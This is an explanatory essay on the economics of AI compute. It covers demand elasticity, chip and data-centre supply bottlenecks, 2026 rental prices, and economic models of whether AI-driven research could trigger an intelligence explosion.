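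A famous bet shows why it is risky to assume that supply will stay slow. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade. After adjusting for inflation, all five were cheaper in 1990, and Ehrlich paid. As Simon had argued, high prices encourage people to open mines, recycle and use other materials. Ehrlich would have won in some other decades, so the bet does not show that prices always fall. Compute also differs from metals, because no other product can replace an advanced chip as readily as aluminium can replace copper in a wire. But Simon's argument is about what happens once producers have had time to respond, so it is consistent with a chip shortage that lasts five years and then ends.

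### How much more would people buy?

The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1 per cent. If it is one for engineering work, five times as much engineering lowers the price from $250,000 to $50,000. If it is two, the same fall takes 25 times as much engineering, and if it is one half, about 2.2 times as much.

Elasticity also determines whether better software makes chips more or less valuable. Suppose new software lets each chip do four times as much work while the number of chips stays the same.

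| Price elasticity of demand for AI work | Price of a unit of work | Rental price of a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls to a sixteenth | falls to a quarter |
| 1 | falls to a quarter | unchanged |
| 2 | falls to a half | doubles |

When the elasticity is above one, people buy so much more work as it gets cheaper that their total spending on it rises. This is the *Jevons paradox*, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal.

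In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the price elasticity of demand for tokens that firms buy through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They compared companies that sell access to the same model and measured how usage responded when one changed its price from one day to the next. The estimated elasticity was just above one. Some of that response came from customers switching between sellers of the same model, which adds nothing to total demand, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also found that total demand responds little to price, although developers used some very cheap models for many more tasks.

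A firm can't redesign its work around cheaper AI in a matter of days, so the long-run elasticity could be much higher. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. Greater efficiency therefore doesn't always reduce spending. These figures don't measure an elasticity, though, because models were also gaining new abilities, which people will pay for even if nothing gets cheaper.

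Spending on computers in the United States rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of national output in 2000, as prices collapsed. It then fell as a share of output, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated, since a second phone is of little use to someone who already has one. The market for chatbots could become saturated too.

AI that could replace workers would have a far larger market than today's AI. According to an Epoch AI comparison from early 2025, American firms and households spent about 0.6 per cent of national output on computing hardware, while about 60 per cent went to workers. If AI systems could do all that work, firms would be willing to spend up to a hundred times as much on compute as they did then. This is an upper limit on total spending for the same work, not a forecast of the price per chip, because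 the money could also buy a hundred times as many chips. Elasticities measured in today's market are a poor guide to that situation, since today's buyers are not choosing between a chip and an employee for most jobs.

### Labour that comes from a factory

Some writers on AI have pointed out that two contradictory rules of economics apply to labour made in factories. One comes from experience with human workers. Populations have grown many times over without running out of useful things to do, and skilled people who start businesses find new work as well as doing the old. If AI systems can do the same, the price of their work should stay high however many there are.

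The other rule comes from experience with manufactured goods. When demand for bicycles rises, the price goes up at first, but falls again as manufacturers build factories and learn to produce more cheaply. Factories can make more chips and robots too, so by this rule the price of AI labour should fall to a low cost of production.

The first rule describes demand, which keeps growing as AI systems find more to do, and the second describes supply. The price at any moment depends on which grows faster, so neither rule determines it alone. An economist who calls AI "just another kind of capital" may be assuming without argument that its uses will run out, as they would for bicycles. Someone who multiplies today's salaries by the number of future chips may be assuming that factories cannot respond by making more.

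If both rules hold, an AI worker always produces much more than it costs to build, and factories can always build more. Investors would keep reinvesting the profits, and the economy would grow far faster than any in history. This conflicts with a third rule, that advanced economies grow by a few per cent a year, so at least one of the three must be wrong. If growth stays slow after full automation, either additional AI workers soon run out of valuable work or something stops factories from making them.

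The AI unit that costs $100,000 shows how the economy could look if the third rule fails. Competition keeps its purchase price at the cost of building it, as the rule for manufactured goods predicts, yet each unit still earns $60,000 a year, as the rule for labour predicts. Both can happen because returns on all investment are high and the economy is growing quickly, so the two rules contradict each other only if we assume that growth stays normal.

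### When there is more compute than work

The rental price of compute could also collapse. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) extends Ide and Talamàs's model to an economy with a limited number of problems that AI can work on. As long as there are more problems than compute, every unit of compute is busy and rents for what AI can produce working alone. If there is more compute than problems, some of it is idle, and its owners will accept any price rather than earn nothing. The rental price then falls to zero, and the income goes to whoever controls the problems. For example, a firm with exclusive access to a hospital's records could keep the whole value of analysing them.

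New tasks can prevent a glut of compute, but somebody has to prepare them. A firm that wants AI to handle its contracts has to specify the job, supply the right documents and check the results. Suppose an hour of compute spent on a $100 task succeeds four times out of five, so its expected value is $80. If preparing each task costs $30, firms keep creating tasks until all the compute is in use, and competition between firms raises the price of compute to $50 an hour. If preparation costs $90, nobody creates new tasks, and any compute beyond what existing tasks need is worthless. In Garicano's model, the price of compute therefore depends as much on data access, liability rules and ways to verify results as on the AI's ability.

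The price of compute can also fall to zero if AI cannot work without people. In Ide and Talamàs' model, AI that can only give advice earns nothing when compute is abundant, because human time limits how much advice people can use. *The Turing Valley* (2024) reaches a similar result: when people and machines work together, the gain goes to whichever is scarce. Garicano gives radiology as an example. By 2017, AI models did better than radiologists on some tests, but hospitals still need a person for each case, and by 2025 demand for radiologists was higher than ever.

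Even a fixed number of chips could lose value if each became productive enough. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) considers a product that people want only in a fixed amount. If compute and other inputs have equal weights in a Cobb–Douglas production function, a tenfold improvement in technology cuts the other inputs needed alongside the fixed stock of chips by a factor of 100. Equal weights also mean that total payments to compute equal total payments to the other inputs, so payments to compute fall by a factor of 100 too. If each unit of the product instead requires a set amount of compute, and people still want more than the chips can deliver, the chips still earn rent. Song relied heavily on AI tools for the derivations, but this result is easy to check by hand.

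The price is unlikely to fall to zero, since owners would switch off chips that did not earn back the cost of their electricity. A glut should also end on its own, because nobody replaces chips that earn only their running costs. The stock shrinks as old chips wear out, and the price recovers enough to cover the cost of making new ones. Investors would still lose most of what they had spent on the existing chips. Fear of that loss gives them a reason to build fewer chips now, which makes a shortage more likely if AI turns out to be as useful as its developers hope.

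### Why expensive compute favours efficient models

A high price for compute would push people towards better AI models. Adding the same cost to two versions of a good makes the better version relatively cheaper, which is called the *Alchian–Allen effect* after the economists Armen Alchian and William Allen. Suppose two models each need an hour on a chip to do a task, and on top of the chip cost their developers charge $2 for the ordinary model and $8 for the better one. With chips at $2 an hour, the task costs $4 or $10, so the better model is two and a half times as expensive. With chips at $20 an hour, the task costs $22 or $28, so the better model is only 27 per cent more expensive.

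The effect is stronger if the better model also uses less compute. Suppose it does in one hour what the ordinary model does in three. If compute costs $2 an hour, the better model saves $4 per task, and at $20 an hour it saves $40. Its developer can charge up to that much more per task than a competitor selling the ordinary model and still win the customer. Free models that anyone can download would lose some of their advantage, because users still have to pay for the chips to run them.

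However, the newest model is not always the most efficient use of chips. Some of Dwarkesh Patel's readers argued that ten copies of a smaller model may be better than one copy of the largest. The better choice depends on the task. A thousand copies of a weak model may all fail on a problem that a stronger one can solve, but using the stronger one to translate a menu wastes chips. Expensive chips would also encourage developers to improve small models.

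Purchases in 2025 fit this mixed picture. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price per token stayed roughly constant while the price of a given level of ability fell steeply, which suggests that buyers used the savings to move to better models. But 90 per cent of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index of ability, while the best scored above 0.7. Programmers used models close to the best, while people who wanted role-play or translation used much weaker ones. Open models cost almost 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar scores but supplied only about a quarter of tokens in December 2025. Many customers were therefore paying for something the scores did not measure.

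These choices date from when compute was fairly cheap, and the Alchian–Allen effect predicts a shift towards efficient models as compute gets more expensive. Today's uses of AI would not necessarily become unaffordable. If chips rented for ten times as much but software needed only a twentieth of the compute to make the same video, the video would cost half as much as before. The higher price would first affect users who want the newest abilities, because developers have had the least time to make those abilities cheaper to run.

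## What limits the supply of compute today, and how have prices responded?

A new data centre needs electricity, a building and chips. Electricity was the main shortage in 2025, but greatly increasing the supply of chips takes longer, because chip factories take years to build and depend on machines that only one company makes. Renting a chip became much more expensive during 2026, but prices began to fall in the autumn.

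### From the power plant to the mirrors

The table follows a data centre back through its supply chain. Most of the figures come from *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, and from lead times that Epoch AI compiled in 2025. The figure for buildings comes from *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026). A *wafer* is the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns on it.

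| Input | Supply in 2026 | Time to expand it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | At least 16 makers of gas equipment, with orders for hundreds of gigawatts | 2–3 years for a large power plant, less for small generators |
| Buildings | 60 gigawatts under construction in October | 8 months to 3 years |
| Packaging | No longer the main shortage | Less than for a chip factory |
| Memory | 170,000 wafers per gigawatt | About 2 years, with few new factories before late 2027 |
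| Processors | 61,000 wafers per gigawatt | 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4–5 to build one from scratch |
| EUV machines | About 70 a year, rising to about 100 by 2030 | 12–18 months to deliver one, longer to raise output |
| Mirrors | About 18 per machine, or 1,300 a year | Years, because few people can make them |

Electricity is the easiest of these to get by paying more. Owners who cannot wait for a grid connection can generate their own power with converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells or solar panels with batteries. Such equipment can cost $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for an efficient gas plant. The difference is $2 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of the whole data centre at $41 billion, so the expensive generators add only about 5 per cent.

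Workers may be harder to find than generators. About 5,000 people worked on a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Companies can reduce the number needed on site by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers, with their power and cooling equipment, before shipping them.

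Packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, held back AI chip production a couple of years ago. Packaging plants are simpler than chip factories, so that shortage was easier to fix. Memory is a bigger problem. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as the memory in a phone. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. Prices took about a year to reflect the demand from AI, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building. Until the new factories open, AI companies get more memory mainly by outbidding phone and PC makers.

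TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the processors. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process and 6,000 made with an older one. Each 3-nanometre wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The other wafers, including those for memory, raise the total to about 2 million. One machine can do 75 passes an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so it does about 590,000 a year. Supplying a gigawatt of chips each year therefore takes about three and a half machines, which together cost $1.2 billion.

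The Dutch company ASML makes all the EUV machines. Inside each one, a laser hits droplets of tin to produce the light, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct it. A small flaw in a mirror's thin layers can spoil the pattern. Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on these mirrors, all of them highly specialised. ASML assembles each machine, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months.

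In 2026 and 2027, chip companies are mainly short of factory space for machines. They already had 250 to 300 EUV machines in March, enough to make 70 to 85 gigawatts of AI chips a year if used for nothing else. Dylan Patel expects EUV machines to become the limit around 2028. With 700 of them in 2030, chip companies could make at most 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, minus whatever capacity still goes to phones and PCs.

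Older factories could add some supply, since they can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines. But each chip would do less, so a model would have to run on more of them and would lose time passing data between them. Dylan Patel points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some models about 20 times as fast as its earlier Hopper chips, much more than the difference in their arithmetic speeds. Both generations are made with the same manufacturing process, so the gain came from better design, some of which would also work at 7 nanometres. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against using older factories.

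### Where the yearly growth comes from

Dwarkesh Patel divides the growth of AI compute into three factors. Better chips multiply it by 1.4 each year, new factories by 1.2, and wafers diverted from phones and other devices by 1.8. Together, these factors multiply compute by three each year.

The figure for new factories is consistent with the number of EUV machines. If chip companies start with 275 machines and add 70, the stock grows by 25 per cent. In 2030 they might add 100 to a stock of about 600, which would increase it by only 17 per cent.

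The factor of 1.8 cannot last, because AI companies will run out of wafers to take. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers to rise from 60 to 86 per cent by the end of 2027. That is a 1.4-fold increase, and going from 86 to 100 per cent would add only another sixth. With the other two factors alone, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year and double every 16 months, instead of every seven or eight. The slowdown may be more gradual, because Apple is moving its phone chips to a newer 2-nanometre process, and AI companies could later take over wafers there too.

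Epoch AI's October 2026 figures show that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 those additions grew sixfold. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, summarised in *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), was that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two figures are compatible because one measures additions and the other measures total capacity, and because the earlier estimate includes the 2023 boom.

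Suppose total capacity was 2 units at the end of 2022, and 1 of those was added that year. If additions grew sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold in each of the next two years, they would be 6, 15 and 37.5 units. Total capacity would reach 60.5 units at the end of 2025. It would have grown 3.1-fold a year on average, but only 2.6-fold in the last year.

Dwarkesh Patel's threefold figure is for the leading AI companies, which have been buying a growing share of the world's compute. According to the August 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, OpenAI and Anthropic are getting about 30 per cent of the compute that comes online in 2026 and will get 40 to 50 per cent in 2027. Growth of 2.5-fold in the world's compute would fit the breakdown if the wafers taken from other devices contributed a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.8. Losing that factor would then slow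 growth to 1.7-fold.

### Six billion dollars of factory, a trillion of revenue

In the August interview, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that $6 billion invested in chip factories and their tools yields a gigawatt of chips every year. By the end of the fifth year, the first year's chips would have run for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. If each gigawatt brings in $100 billion a year, revenue would total $1.5 trillion. Even if other companies in the supply chain took half, the rest would be more than 100 times the investment.

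The multiple is this large mostly because it compares the revenue of the whole chain with the cost of only one part. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price, five gigawatts of data centres would cost another $205 billion, and including that cost reduces the multiple from 250 to about seven.

The $100 billion is also higher than current revenue. Dylan Patel said that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 billion per gigawatt, but only on the compute it used to serve customers, which is about 40 per cent of a typical lab's total. At that rate, a gigawatt of lab compute would bring in $20 billion a year, and 15 gigawatt-years would bring in $300 billion. With an investment of $211 billion plus running costs, the business would be sound if the newest chips kept earning after the fifth year, but the return would be far less than a hundredfold. The factory would also take two or three years to build, so five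 years after the decision to build it, its chips would have supplied at most 6 gigawatt-years.

If a shortage of $6 billion factories is holding up $41 billion data centres, the data centres' owners could afford to pay several times the cost of the factories to end it, so it is still puzzling that the shortage persists.

### Why suppliers have not caught up

One reason is that suppliers far down the chain hear about demand late and discount what they hear. They remember earlier booms that ended in losses, so each plans for a little less than its customer asks for. If six companies in a row each plan for 10 per cent less, the last one builds for 53 per cent of the original demand. In March 2026, Zeiss saw no need to make enough mirrors for 100 EUV machines a year. By August it was planning to reach that number by the end of the decade.

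Prices could signal growing demand faster, but ASML has never raised its prices by more than its lithography machines improved. Dylan Patel thinks anyone who could buy a machine for $400 million should be able to resell it later for more than $1 billion. Speculators have made this kind of trade with gas turbines, but ASML would be unlikely to sell to them.

Finance is a second obstacle. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. These data centres and work on later projects would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 per cent of national output a year. No earlier American boom in canals, railways, electricity or highways was as large relative to the economy. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together invested $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections that they will invest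 over $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projects that this will happen in the third quarter.

The companies therefore increasingly borrow, or rent buildings that investors own. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that this adds debt to data centres whose value depends on a few tenants and on chips that may soon be out of date. Dylan Patel's firm expects $11 trillion of investment worldwide from 2024 to 2029, $5 trillion of it borrowed. Patel guesses that Meta, which now borrows at 5 to 6 per cent, would pay 8. The higher rate would add about $1 billion a year to the cost of a $41 billion data centre, which is small compared with the $10 to $15 billion that a gigawatt usually rents for. Higher interest rates alone would therefore stop little construction, though much of it would stop if lenders refused to lend.

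Lenders have good reason to be careful, since nobody knows how much AI will earn. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to increase their spending in steps, checking the returns before each increase. It estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the wait for those returns.

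Local opposition can also delay projects. Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) describes new political risks to data centre approvals after the November elections. In the August interview, Dylan Patel mentioned moratoriums in Texas and an attempt in Ohio to make developers pay their neighbours' property taxes.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think people overestimate the effect of moratoriums. They list 40 sites, totalling more than 24 gigawatts, where construction is well advanced and the owners plan to open in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 gigawatts to open that year, while SemiAnalysis had forecast 43. Since those 40 sites alone would almost reach Gerstner's total, the higher figure seems more likely. Opposition should matter more for later years, because it is easier to stop a project before construction starts.

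### What renters pay

The price of compute depends heavily on how long the customer commits to paying for it (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, 2026).

| Commitment | Example | Yearly price per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google, estimated by the bank HSBC | $22–50 million |
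| 3 years | IREN's recent contracts | Over $20 million |
| 5 years | Contracts of IREN and Nscale | $9.7–18.7 million |

Building a megawatt of data-centre capacity costs $8.6 to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years, so the cheapest five-year contracts barely cover construction. Most cloud companies have to accept long contracts because lenders want a committed customer before construction starts. SpaceX and Meta can pay for data centres first and find customers later. Most of the scarcity rent therefore goes to companies that have finished data centres without long-term tenants.

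Google's contract with SpaceX shows how large that rent can be. Dwarkesh Patel reported in July that Google was paying $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, a mix of GB200s and GB300s. That is about $11.20 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot price at the time, or $98,000 per chip each year. Van Nieuwerburgh's typical 200-megawatt data centre would hold about 84,000 GB300s and cost $8.2 billion, or $97,000 per chip. A year's rent at Google's rate would therefore pay for the chips, the building and the power equipment, but not the running costs.

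Even old chips have gained value. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. It rented for about $2 an hour in 2024, and some AI companies have since signed two- or three-year contracts at prices as high as $2.40. If newer chips had been available in unlimited numbers, the H100's rent should have fallen to about $1 by 2026.

TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* gives Silicon Data's figures for rental prices of the newer B200. From May to November 2026, the spot price rose 28 per cent, the price of 12-month contracts rose 22 per cent and the price of 24-month contracts rose 14 per cent. If the price of a 24-month contract is roughly the average of the prices of two one-year contracts, the price of the second year rose 6 per cent. Renters seem to have expected the shortage to ease within about a year.

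Memory prices rose even faster. The price of phone memory had tripled by March 2026, from $3 or $4 per gigabyte to about $12. This adds about $100 to Apple's costs for an iPhone with 12 gigabytes. Makers of cheap phones have thinner margins, and the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Oppo were halving their production of cheaper models. Dylan Patel predicted that worldwide phone sales would fall from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027.

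### Why rents fell in November

In late November SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate. Parekh also cites Ornn's index of actual rental deals. By the end of the month, rents had fallen 24 per cent since mid-October for the B300 and about 9 per cent since early November for the B200.

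This fall helps to test explanations for the earlier rise. Higher costs explain little of that rise. More expensive memory raises the price of new chips, which may push some renters towards old ones, but short rental contracts cost about four times as much as construction.

Tighter credit is a more plausible explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with falling rents. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that Nvidia has promised guarantees of up to $118 billion for its cloud customers, which suggests that some could not borrow enough by themselves. If lenders stopped financing data centres, cloud companies would buy fewer chips, which should leave servers unsold and let companies with working data centres charge more. Servers did go unsold in November, but rents fell, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A shortage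 of buildings would not produce that combination either.

More supply or weaker demand would lower compute prices, and there are signs of both. A new American rule stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, so sellers can offer those chips to American customers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some start-ups are quietly trying to sublet servers they have rented.

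Either change can move the spot price even if it is small, because long contracts cover most compute. If contracts cover 90 per cent of chips and companies sublet 2 per cent of all chips, spot supply rises by a fifth. The B200 still rented for $8.92 an hour in early December, compared with $6.38 three months earlier. The November fall is therefore stronger evidence of a thin spot market than of an end to the shortage.

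A different input may be in short supply in 2027. JPMorgan expects manufacturers to ship 23.3 million AI chips that year, up from 16.3 million in 2026. At 1.5 to 2.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, those chips would need 35 to 56 gigawatts, and SemiAnalysis forecast 43 gigawatts of new data centres. Small errors in either forecast would determine whether chips or data centres run short.

### Who has taken the margin

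In 2023 Nvidia and its manufacturers made most of the money. Memory companies made none, although AI chips could not run without memory. OpenAI spent more running GPT-4 than it earned from it. TSMC has since raised prices slowly. It invested about $100 billion over three years, while Dwarkesh Patel put Nvidia's earnings at $40 billion in a single quarter.

The AI companies began to earn good margins later. According to Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's margin was 40 per cent in 2025 and probably above 80 per cent in 2026 on its Fable models. Part of the gain came from contracts that the AI companies had signed while compute was cheap. The cloud company CoreWeave could not raise most of its prices because more than 98 per cent of its compute was on contracts of over three years. During 2026, memory makers and owners of uncommitted data centres, above all SpaceX, took a larger share by raising prices.

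Dylan Patel believes that users gain more than any of these companies do. The examples in the August interview, such as the trading firm Jane Street and Meta's advertising business, are plausible but unmeasured. Token prices are better evidence. From late August to late November, Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent while B200 rents rose 48 per cent.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that the AI industry's costs increasingly exceed what it can charge. The price changes alone do not show this, because software can lower the cost per token by increasing the number of tokens a chip produces. Dylan Patel also says Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter.

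To keep the same margin as in August, an AI company would need to get 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour if it rented chips at the spot price, or about twice as many if it had a five-year contract. Selling more tokens would help only if customers spent more in total, but Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses that use AI most are slowing their spending the fastest.

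## Can AI research get round a shortage of compute?

When chips are scarce, companies can get more AI labour by running each AI worker on fewer of them. That takes better software, which AI systems now help to write. If better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software again, the supply of AI labour could keep growing even without new chips.

### How research feeds back into itself

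Let C be the compute that runs AI researchers, and A the number of researchers that each unit of compute can run. (A now measures the efficiency of software, not the output of a unit of capital as in the AK model.) The supply of research labour is then

L = CA.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, combines this with an equation that Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

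dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>.

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ were one, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. It is usually less than one, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster that percentage falls as efficiency rises.

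Replacing L with CA gives

dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>,

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth of A = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>λ−β</sup>.

With compute fixed, A is the only term on the right-hand side that changes. A rise in A adds researchers, which speeds up progress, but it also leaves only harder ideas to find, which slows progress down. If λ is larger than β, the first effect is stronger and growth accelerates without limit, while a smaller λ means that growth slows. Extra compute makes growth faster in both cases, but growth still slows over time if λ is smaller than β.

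Suppose λ is 0.6, so that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52 per cent. If β is 0.9, each doubling of efficiency slows a given team's progress by 46 per cent, and the two effects together lower the growth rate by 19 per cent. If β is 0.3, the team's progress slows by only 19 per cent, and the growth rate rises by 23 per cent. In the table, the first doubling takes a year in both cases.

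| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes if β = 0.9 | Months it takes if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| 5th | 28 | 5.2 |
| 10th | 78 | 1.8 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take 30 years in the first case and less than five in the second. One gigawatt supplies a few million workers today, so a thousandfold gain would let it supply billions.

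The formula also implies that efficiency in the second case becomes infinite after 5.3 years, which is impossible. Ord points out that each round takes time, because developers have to train and test a new system before it can help to build the next one. The thirteenth doubling in the second case takes just under a month. If a new system also took a month to produce, every later one would have to more than double efficiency for growth to keep accelerating. Ord shows that efficiency in a model of this kind can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of a round shrinks towards zero, though growth can still be very fast if it doesn't.

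In these equations, the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence stays fixed. Ord therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### How large are the returns to research?

Economists can estimate λ/β from past growth. If technology improves at a steady rate, the growing number of researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. λ/β then equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If it is above one, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency, which provides more than enough extra research capacity for the next doubling.

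For the economy as a whole, the ratio is about one third, so research effort has to double three times for productivity to double once. This figure is uncertain because productivity statistics miss many improvements in quality, and because people not counted as researchers also improve how firms work.

For semiconductors, the ratio of density doublings to research doublings is about five. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling chip density every two years required 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled a little over four times while density doubled about 21 times. But a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't necessarily do twice as much useful work, and some of the improvement came from spending on better factories.

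Software matters most here, and estimates for it lie close to the threshold of one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects earlier estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies wholly above one. Tadepalli's own estimate of 1.07 is based on software efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. If efficiency had really grown only twofold a year, the estimate would be 0.8 and the process would fizzle out.

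Efficiency is hard to measure, and published figures for its growth differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's preferred source tracks how much less compute AI models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, but its estimates are based on the prices of a small number of open models over a short period. Tadepalli therefore combines it with estimates based on training compute, which measure a different kind of efficiency.

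### When sectors improve one another

Software research could also slow down by itself but keep accelerating as part of a larger feedback loop. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model AI as one sector in an economy where advances in each sector can help research in the others.

As a simplified example, suppose λ/β is 0.8 for software and one third for manufacturing, so neither passes the threshold on its own. AI researchers work in both sectors, and doubling manufacturing productivity lets the economy make twice as many chips. Each doubling of research labour eventually brings 0.8 doublings of workers per chip and 0.33 doublings of chips. Together these produce 1.13 doublings of AI labour, so the combined loop accelerates.

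Adding chip design, with its ratio of five, to the software loop makes the loop more likely to accelerate in the end, but slower to start. A software update can reach every existing chip within days, whereas a new chip design adds nothing until a factory has made the chips, and new factories take several years to build.

### Tasks that AI researchers cannot do

The equation L = CA holds only if enough AI workers can replace any human researcher. Tadepalli rejects this assumption, because no number of first-year computing students would match one exceptional researcher. In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks that complement one another. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work AI does on them per unit of compute.

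Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for runaway growth. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest, as Jones's weak links do in the wider economy. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unlimited compute could raise research output at most about sixfold if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 per cent. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks, and the number of AI researchers does not grow.

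Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days. Given how the lengths of METR's test tasks are distributed, each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that remained for people. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to extra compute.

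The resulting return for capability is 3.45, far above the threshold of one, while the return for efficiency is 1.07. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges that published studies suggest. Both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of the draws, and the return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth.

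Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The capability estimate is particularly fragile because it assumes that METR's 96 timed tasks represent AI research, including projects that take people many months. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

### Experiments also need chips

A thousand AI researchers with ideas for training a better model still have to find out which ideas work. They test them by training models, usually small ones, which takes chips. If chips are scarce, adding researchers may only increase the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

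Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this affects the condition for runaway growth. They hold experimental compute fixed and combine it with labour in a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. If labour and compute are gross substitutes, the condition is still that λ exceeds β, because clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments.

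If the elasticity is exactly one and both inputs have equal weight, λ has to be more than twice β for growth to accelerate. The accelerating case in the table, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, would instead grow at a constant rate. Even the estimate of λ/β for language models, 1.89, would be too low. Counting experimental compute as an input also lowers the estimates of this ratio. If experimental compute has tripled every year, about as fast as the leading companies' total compute, Tadepalli's estimate falls from 1.07 to 0.94.

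If labour and compute are gross complements, growth can become explosive only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause explosive growth.

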